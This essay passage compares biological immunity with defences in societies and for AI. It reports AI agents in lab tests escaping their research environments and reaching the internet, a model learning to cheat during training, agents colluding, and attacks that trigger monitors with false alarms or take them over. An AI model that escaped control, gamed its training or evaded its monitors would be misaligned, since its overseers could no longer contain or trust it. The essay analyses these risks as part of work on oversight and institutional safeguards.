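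David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He argued that China would race ahead if American companies paused all development. Days before OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

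Neither company has published the total cost, but OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models being monitored. The extra computing continues after a pause ends, so it is more likely than the pause to become a chronic burden.

But the threat was real, and the September pause exposed serious weaknesses. OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, so fixing it also protected people outside OpenAI. However, OpenAI said the tests didn't find a route to the internet that agents could easily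 use while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI could perhaps have run these tests without stopping training, so the flaws are better evidence for testing than for pausing. But continuing would have meant training powerful agents in an environment that agents could escape, as the tests showed.

The pauses were also short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If OpenAI had made no progress during its two pauses, it would have lost 25 days, or about 7% to 14% of such a lead. The loss could be smaller because other work continued, or larger if moving work to safer systems caused further delays.

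On this evidence, the August and September pauses don't look like an overreaction. They had real triggers, they were limited, and the companies that ordered them bore much of the burden. The evidence doesn't show that they were long enough. In a separate review, outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

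Some critics think the companies are doing too little. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune he wants slowdowns that are predictable and outsiders can verify (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In November, Anthropic went further and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, without an incident to prompt it. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

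*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the reasons for ending the delay. Claims of overreaction are also hard to check, because without a published condition for restarting, outsiders can't tell whether a pause has gone on too long or ended too soon.

### Provoking a response on purpose

If a response does enough harm, an attacker can use it as a weapon. *Salmonella* does something like this in the gut. Winter and colleagues (2010) showed in mice that the inflammation it provokes produces tetrathionate, a chemical that *Salmonella* can use for respiration but most competing gut bacteria can't. The immune response therefore helps *Salmonella* outgrow them.

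*The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) describes terrorist attacks meant to provoke a government into indiscriminate retaliation, which turns more people against it. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plot cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000. Brown University's Costs of War project put the US cost of the wars that followed at about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans. Osama bin Laden said in 2004 that he wanted to bankrupt the United States. Al-Qaeda clearly didn't need comparable resources to provoke spending on that scale, though not all of the spending was necessarily wasted.

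A computer system can be much easier to provoke. Suppose a bank locks an account for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords. An attacker who knows 10,000 usernames can keep all of those accounts locked by making about 28 wrong guesses a second. A company could also plant false signs that a competitor's AI agent had turned dangerous, so that the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's guardians isolate the agent.

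OpenAI's rule of pausing whatever staff can't clear within 30 minutes could also attract attacks that set off false alarms on purpose. As a hypothetical example, if a rival could cause one false alarm a week and each took a day to clear, the affected training would lose about 14% of its time. The rule may still be worthwhile, because ignoring a real alarm could do far more harm.

A defender can choose a first response that does little harm, so that an attacker gains less by triggering it. The bank could slow repeated attempts or ask for a second proof of identity instead of locking the account. Limiting the number of automatic shutdowns would also help, but an attacker could use up the limit before starting the real attack.

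### When protection destroys a community

Two philosophers have argued that protection can harm a community even when no attacker plans it. In *Immunitas* (2002), Roberto Esposito starts with the Latin word *munus*, a duty or gift that people owe one another, which is the root of both "community" and "immunity". Members of a community share the duty, and someone who is immune is exempt from it. In Rome, for example, an immune person might not have to pay a tax.

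Esposito concludes that immunity protects people by loosening the ties between them. He accepts some of this loosening, since a community without any protection wouldn't survive. But if people protect themselves from every risk that others bring, they lose the contact and obligations that made them a community. He points to a mother's tolerance of her fetus as evidence that protection needn't reject everything foreign.

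In an October 2001 interview in New York, published in *Philosophy in a Time of Terror* (2003), Jacques Derrida used "autoimmunity" to mean that a living thing or a society destroys its own defences. This differs from the medical meaning, in which the defences attack the body's tissue. Derrida noted that the United States had helped train and arm some of the people who later became its enemies. He also argued that a war on terror would regenerate the hatred it was meant to defeat.

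Jacques Derrida's *Rogues* (2003) gives the example of Algeria. An Islamist party led after the first round of an election in December 1991, and the authorities cancelled the second round, suspending democracy partly on the ground that the party would abolish it. The civil war that followed killed many tens of thousands of people. Nobody can know what the party would have done in power, so the case doesn't prove that cancelling the vote was the worse choice.

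Too little protection can also destroy a community. The political scientist Karl Loewenstein argued in 1937 that European democracies had let fascists use democratic freedoms to end democracy. He wanted a "militant democracy" that would restrict its enemies before they could take power. West Germany adopted a version of this after the war, and only its Constitutional Court can ban a party. The court banned two in the 1950s, and German democracy survived. The measures still did harm, since West German courts convicted thousands of communists in the 1950s and 1960s.

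In 2017, the court refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party. It found that the party wanted to abolish the democratic order but was too weak to have a realistic chance of succeeding, so a ban would be too large a response.

Esposito and Derrida can accept most of this reply, because neither opposes all protection. But their theories don't specify how much protection is too much, so a critic could call almost any security measure autoimmune after it had gone wrong. Pradeu and Cooper made a similar objection to danger theory. Derrida also makes a narrower point, that the most dangerous defences disable the courts, elections or newspapers that could correct them. This is more useful because a designer can test for it in advance.

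### Restraints for institutions

Institutions can copy some of the ways the body limits its immune responses. They can also use appeals and compensation, which have no biological counterpart.

| Restraint | Counterpart in the body | Most useful when a response |
|---|---|---|
| Graded responses | Adaptive immunity follows innate immunity | Is too large |
| Expiry dates | Short lives of active T cells | Doesn't stop |
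| Independent confirmation | Second signal | Has a harmless trigger |
| Appeal | None | Hits the wrong person, or hits too hard |
| Compensation | None | Costs the defender too little |
| A body that ends responses | Regulatory T cells and the active ending of inflammation | Doesn't stop |

The evidence best supports graded responses. AgentAntibody, for example, was far less useful when it abandoned whole tasks than when it limited its response. Anthropic used a small response in February 2026, when it saw signs that a model was learning to cheat. It rolled the training back three days, changed the environments and continued. Graded responses can cause delay, so a defender facing a fast attack may need permission to skip steps.

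Expiry dates limit a power less than they appear to, because a legislature can renew the power by habit, as Congress did with Section 215. The national emergency that President Bush declared on 14 September 2001 needs renewal every year, but the president alone can renew it, and presidents did so for more than two decades. An expiry date works better if someone other than the user of the power decides whether to renew it, and requires evidence that the power has achieved something.

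Independent confirmation prevents many false alarms but is less effective at preventing excessive responses, because two monitors can both detect an attack and still trigger a ruinous shutdown. For highly disruptive responses, confirmation should therefore cover the proposed action as well as the threat.

Appeals can correct both kinds of mistake, but only if people know what has happened to them. Americans couldn't effectively challenge the collection of their phone records while it was secret. In May 2015, after the leak, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 didn't authorise it. Appeals also need to be fast, because a hearing after six months is little use to a small company whose bank has cut it off from payments.

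Having to compensate others makes defenders consider the harm they cause. Delta sued CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage, but CrowdStrike said its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million, or under 2% of the loss Delta claimed. A company with such a limit has less reason to test its updates carefully. But full liability could make defenders hesitate during a real attack, so a public fund may be a better way to compensate people harmed by emergency measures. Governments already pay farmers for healthy animals that officials kill to contain an outbreak, which gives farmers less reason to hide disease.

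A separate authority should decide when to end a response, because those running it may be judged more harshly for stopping too soon than for stopping too late. Ending a response is also different from weakening the defence. *Immunosuppression in Sepsis* makes the same distinction in medicine, where the body can end inflammation without suppressing its immunity. The authority should set the conditions for stopping before pressure to continue builds. For example, when Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in spring 2026, it set strict criteria for each team's return, and most teams had met them by early summer. By contrast, OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was "confident" in its additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

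An authority of this kind can also end a response too early. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some real faults in training environments as false alarms. The authority should therefore have to give reasons and be able to restart a response quickly.

An authority meant to end emergency measures also needs the power to do so, and members whom the people running those measures can't dismiss. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could only advise Congress, and the mass collection of phone records continued for almost two years after its report. In January 2025, the Trump administration removed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum.

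## Where does a society differ from a body, and how much does it matter?

A body doesn't need to offer its cells appeals or compensation, because they have no separate interests to protect. Nearly all of them carry the same genes, and a skin cell gains nothing by outliving the person it belongs to. Only a few per cent of young T cells leave the thymus alive, but nobody is wronged when the rest die. Citizens, companies and states have separate interests, so a defence that treated them the way a body treats its cells would be tyrannical.

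### Shared genes and shared interests

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping others at one's own expense. If an act costs the helper C offspring and gives a relative B extra offspring, the tendency to perform it spreads when:

r × B > C

Here r measures how closely the two are related. It is close to 1 for two cells of the same body, 0.5 for full siblings and about 0 for strangers. A skin cell leaves no descendants outside the body, so C is about 0, and natural selection almost always favors its sacrificing itself for the body. The left side is about 0 for strangers, so relatedness gives them no reason to make sacrifices for one another.

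Strangers cooperate for other reasons, and institutions can supply some of them. Suppose a company discovers that an AI agent has broken into its systems and expects to lose $2 million in business if it reports the break-in. If a concealed incident has a 10% chance of coming out, reporting is cheaper only if the total penalty for concealment exceeds $20 million. If confidential reporting cut the loss to $1 million, a penalty just over $10 million would be enough. A common threat can also lead opponents to cooperate. In 2003, health officials from Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority began sharing information about outbreaks because infections cross their borders.

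Sharing genes doesn't guarantee that a body's cells will cooperate. A cell that mutates and divides faster than its neighbours will outnumber them, although the resulting tumour may eventually kill the body and itself. Like a society, then, a body has to control members that act against the whole, and the two differ in this respect only in degree. But a body can kill a suspect cell, which a society can't do to a suspect citizen.

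### Who decides what counts as self?

The immune system tolerates gut bacteria and, during pregnancy, a fetus, even though both differ genetically from the body. Self is therefore partly whatever the immune system has learned to accept. A society can also decide what to accept through an agreed procedure. This is fairly easy where one owner has a clear purpose, as when a hospital decides which programs belong on its network.

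Deciding what counts as "self" is much harder when people disagree about what they want protected. A government that classed its critics as an infection could use detectors built for AI threats against them. An AI agent that bargains hard for a customer may look like a threat to the company on the other side. Whoever defines self in such cases gains power over everyone else, and we can't learn from biology who that should be.

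The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter proposes that AI systems monitor one another. It acknowledges that a body's immune system clearly serves its host, whereas in a society of AI agents it is unclear whom the defence serves, who sets its criteria and whether those criteria will stay in line with wider welfare. It suggests letting the criteria emerge from interactions among the AI systems.

The Chapter argues that human values can't serve as a fixed standard for AI systems more capable than people, because those values conflict, change over time and differ between cultures. It adds that rules imposed from outside weaken when their enforcers lose power, while members keep following rules that suit their own interests for as long as those interests last. The Chapter then argues that AI systems have less reason to fight than living things do. They can copy information with very few resources and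 share knowledge without losing it, so they should usually benefit from cooperating.

The last step is the weakest. A program is easy to copy, but running it takes chips and electricity. If agents can multiply freely, they will eventually compete for computing power, much as tumour cells compete for blood supply. The Chapter grants that AI systems depend on physical resources but considers this dependence less acute for now. Many agents also act for people with opposing interests, such as a buyer and a seller.

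Even if AI systems did cooperate with one another, people might not benefit. Agents that collude to raise insurance prices are cooperating, for example, and one that reported the cartel to a regulator would be deviating from the group's norms.

The Chapter supports its proposal by comparing it to the body, whose criteria for self develop through interactions among its own cells. But natural selection shaped the machinery for those interactions, since bodies with badly flawed criteria tended to die young. Standards that AI systems worked out among themselves would face no comparable outside test of whether they protect people, unless people kept the power to reject them. Human disagreement is a better reason to use courts, votes and rules that people can revise than to hand the decision to AI.

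### One civilisation instead of many bodies

Immune systems became effective through an enormous number of deaths. During the 1950s, Australian scientists tested wild rabbits against a standard strain of the myxoma virus. It killed about 90% of them at first, but only about a quarter after the population had been through seven epidemics. This happened because the more resistant rabbits survived and had offspring, not because individual rabbits learned anything.

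A disease that kills 90% of 10,000 rabbits leaves 1,000 survivors to pass on whatever saved them. If a threat has a 90% chance of destroying a single civilisation, there will most likely be no survivors to learn from it. The civilisation's past survival is also weak evidence of good defences, because it can only look back on threats it survived.

In *Learning from the Octopus* (2012), the marine ecologist Rafe Sagarin argued that we can learn about security from nature, because organisms have coped with a dangerous and unpredictable world for billions of years without planning, predicting or trying to be perfect. They rely on many partly independent units that notice changes, respond locally and build on whatever works. Sagarin thought governments should do the same and set open challenges instead of giving orders from the centre. DARPA's contest for programs that find and repair software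 flaws fits his advice well.

His advice suits frequent threats that a society can survive, such as fraud. It is less reassuring about the worst threats, because the organisms he admired are the ones that survived. Biologists estimate that more than 99% of species that ever lived are extinct. People want their own species to last, even though evolution can continue without it.

A defender of the comparison can reply that parts of a civilisation, such as banks, cities and countries, can fail separately, and the rest can learn from the failures. This reply works if the parts are different enough not to fail together. The CrowdStrike update did so much damage because the computers it crashed all ran the same software. Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?*, an advocacy essay, gives a parallel from farming, where more than 80% of the world's banana production depends on varieties susceptible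 to one soil fungus. People can prepare for dangers they have only imagined, as biologists have recently done, so the essay's claim that civilisation is robust only to what it has already met is too strong.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and all the molecules would have to be reversed at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

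In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that a mirror bacterium could infect people, animals and plants while evading most of their defences. The 38 scientists thought building one was at least a decade away. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates 10 to 30 years.

The danger arises because innate immune sensors recognize molecules by their shape. According to *Microbial Primer*, virtually all the microbial molecules these sensors are known to detect have a handedness, so the mirror versions would probably not fit. Some antimicrobial proteins work regardless of handedness, but it isn't clear what would prompt the body to make them if its sensors weren't triggered.

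Adaptive immunity may also struggle with mirror molecules, although its receptors are random and some should bind them. T cells respond to fragments of proteins, and experiments show that the body has difficulty cutting mirror proteins into fragments. T cells may also not get their second signal without an alarm from the innate sensors. The part of immunity that can recognise almost anything depends on parts that recognise only familiar kinds of molecule. A learning monitor for AI agents has the same weakness if it relies on logs that omit the important actions.

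The body might have some defense against mirror cells. Some ordinary bacteria carry mirror amino acids in their outer capsules. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine based on the anthrax capsule that produced antibodies against such molecules without help from T cells, but says this probably wouldn't be enough for survival. Nobody has studied a living mirror cell, and *biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post, says the threat may prove much smaller than feared.

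If the fears are right, it would be too late to learn from the first infection. Many predators and viruses that limit ordinary bacteria couldn't attack mirror bacteria, which might evolve as they spread through soil and water. Mirror antibiotics could protect some people or crops, but nobody could apply them to every ecosystem. Adamala and colleagues distrust built-in safeguards, such as making the bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature, because somebody could later remove those safeguards. They recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that governments and funders also prevent work on key components such as a complete mirror genome.

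Unlike any immune system, a society can recognise a danger before it exists and decide not to create it. Some of the scientists behind the warning about mirror bacteria had long hoped to build one, and most were sceptical of the danger before they studied it. The biologist George Church told WIRED in 2010 that mirror pathogens couldn't infect people, but he later signed the warning. Deciding not to build a mirror bacterium protects people only if everyone able to build one complies.

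### Opponents who can plan

Microbes vary by chance, and the variants that escape a defence leave more descendants. They can't study the defence and design a way round it, but chance variation can still work very well. HIV infects helper T cells, which coordinate much of adaptive immunity. Alan Perelson and his colleagues estimated in 1996 that an untreated patient produces about ten billion virus particles a day. Copying errors keep producing variants that the patient's existing antibodies and T cells don't recognise. Tumours can also evade the immune system. Some display a protein that switches off T cells, and some attract the regulatory T cells that normally prevent autoimmunity.

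Both bodies and societies face attackers that undermine a defence from within, so the comparison with immunity holds up better here than one might expect. But selection works only through variants that succeed now, while a person can accept years of losses for a later gain and prepare for a defence before meeting it.

The attack on xz Utils, a compression tool used throughout the Linux operating system, shows how a society differs from a body. As Torchbearer Community recounts, someone spent years winning the trust of the volunteers who maintained the tool, then inserted a hidden way in. A detector that looked for strangers would have had little reason to suspect a trusted contributor. In 2024 an engineer noticed that logging in took a fraction of a second too long and traced the delay to its cause. The delay worked like one of Matzinger's danger signals, but it exposed the attack only because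 the engineer was curious enough to investigate.

An AI system could run many such campaigns at once. Torchbearer Community argues that evolution searches for weak points slowly and human researchers search narrowly, but a superintelligence could search far more widely. The essay gives this as a reason to stop developing AI until people can control it. It offers no evidence about how fast such a search would be, and defenders can use AI to search too. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the defenders haven't fixed, so attackers could still have the advantage when both sides have equally good AI.

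Planning also creates weaknesses besides the fear of punishment. Police can infiltrate a criminal group because its members may trust the wrong accomplice, and an attacker may give up on a target that looks better defended than it is.

AI systems may also be both defenders and threats, as immune cells can be. Lymphocytes cut their own DNA and multiply quickly, and these useful abilities contribute to lymphoma, a cancer of lymphocytes. An AI monitor needs access to sensitive logs and perhaps the power to isolate other systems, and an attacker who took control of the monitor would gain whatever access and power it had.

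The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter replies that other monitors would catch a monitor that went wrong, but this again depends on the monitors failing independently. It is safer to let most monitors observe but not act, and to keep a way for people to shut systems down without relying on any AI.

### Is an ant colony a better comparison?

An ant colony looks more like a society than a body does, because it consists of separate individuals that move about, meet and do different jobs. *Social immunity* (Cremer, Armitage and Schmid-Hempel, 2007) reviews the defences that social insects carry out together to help keep parasites out or stop them from spreading. These include behaviour, chemical and other bodily defences, and the way a colony organises itself. Some operate all the time, and others start when a parasite appears.

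Human defenders can learn most from how the colony is organised. In *Social network plasticity decreases disease transmission in a eusocial insect*, Stroeymeyt, Grasse and colleagues tagged the ants in 22 black garden ant colonies and tracked their contacts automatically. Even without disease, the ants kept to separate groups more than they would have if they had mixed at random. Those that spent the most time outside, where they were most likely to pick up an infection, had the fewest contacts.

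The researchers then took a tenth of the workers from each colony, all of them foragers. In 11 colonies they exposed these ants to the spores of a deadly fungus, and in the other 11 they used a harmless liquid. They tracked each colony for another 24 hours. The fungus takes one to two days to enter an ant's body, so no ant was ill yet, and any change was a response to exposure.

The exposed foragers spent more time outside and kept further from the rest of the colony, and so did the untreated foragers. Nurses, the workers that care for the young, stayed closer to the brood and moved it deeper into the nest. As a result, the colony's contacts became more divided into groups, and the average chain of contacts between two ants became less direct.

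In simulations, these changes made the queen and nurses less likely to receive a heavy dose of spores and more likely to receive a light one, which is usually harmless and may immunise them. In another 11 colonies, over the nine days after exposure, more untreated foragers than nurses died, and every queen survived.

The experiment is good evidence that ants change their contacts in response to a pathogen. The evidence that these changes help is less direct, because it comes mainly from simulations rather than from a comparison with colonies that couldn't change their contacts. The changes were also small, with the measure of how strongly contacts were grouped, which can approach 1, rising by a few hundredths at most.

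Ants also alter their nests. In *Architectural immunity*, Leckie, Sinha Andon and colleagues added exposed ants to groups digging nests. Leckie told Popular Science, in *Ants ‘social distance’ during a pandemic*, that these groups dug nests with longer routes, more widely spaced entrances and fewer direct links between chambers. Stroeymeyt, who also worked on the study, hopes that people will eventually learn from such methods, but told Daniel (2025) that the results are "too ant-like to have direct application today".

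The general principle still suits computer networks. A hospital can keep its email, payments and patient records on separate networks, then cut more of the links between them when a supplier reports an attack. It can do this before anyone knows which machines the attacker has reached, and restore the links later. As in the colony, this also slows useful traffic.

### What a free society should not copy

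Ants kill some of their sick. In *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies*, Pull, Ugelvig and colleagues (2018) exposed pupae of another garden ant to the fungus. Workers pulled infected pupae from their cocoons, bit holes in them and sprayed them with acid, usually before the fungus could spread. The workers missed some infections, since 25% of the exposed pupae left in their cocoons were also infected. On average, 85% of the pupae they unpacked had infections that later produced spores, and the other 15% or so were apparently false alarms. A colony can survive such errors, but that share of innocent victims would be unacceptable in any decent legal system.

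The sick pupae even signal for this treatment. Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, found that infected worker pupae increased two chemicals on their surface, but only when adult workers were present to detect them. Infected queen pupae did not signal, and they could control their infections. When the researchers put the signalling pupae's chemicals on healthy pupae, workers unpacked more of those too, though the result for worker pupae was barely significant. A false signal can therefore lead workers to unpack a healthy pupa, just as planted evidence might get a harmless AI agent shut down.

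Hamilton's rule explains the sacrifice. Worker ants are usually closely related and don't reproduce, so a worker loses almost nothing by dying and may save many relatives. *Sociality and parasite transmission* calls such workers "dispensable individuals". It adds that in many other social animals, where every member can reproduce, members come into conflict over who should take the risks. Meerkats, for example, have to settle who watches for predators. People are in a similar position, so a defence that always put the same workers or neighbourhoods at risk would need their consent, and probably payment.

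Ants also immunise one another without consent. *Immunity in Society* describes an experiment in which ants covered in spores passed small doses to their nestmates. The nestmates were more likely to survive a later infection, but 2% of them died from the small dose. A government that released a weak computer virus to make everyone improve their security would be doing much the same thing. Penetration testing gives companies a similar benefit with their consent.

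The pupae's willingness to signal that they are sick is useful mainly as a contrast with how members of a society behave. Dawson and colleagues note that sick animals living among unrelated ones often hide their illness, because the others may attack or exclude them. Companies have similar reasons to stay quiet about AI incidents, so regulators who want early warnings have to make sure an honest report leads to help and a limited response.
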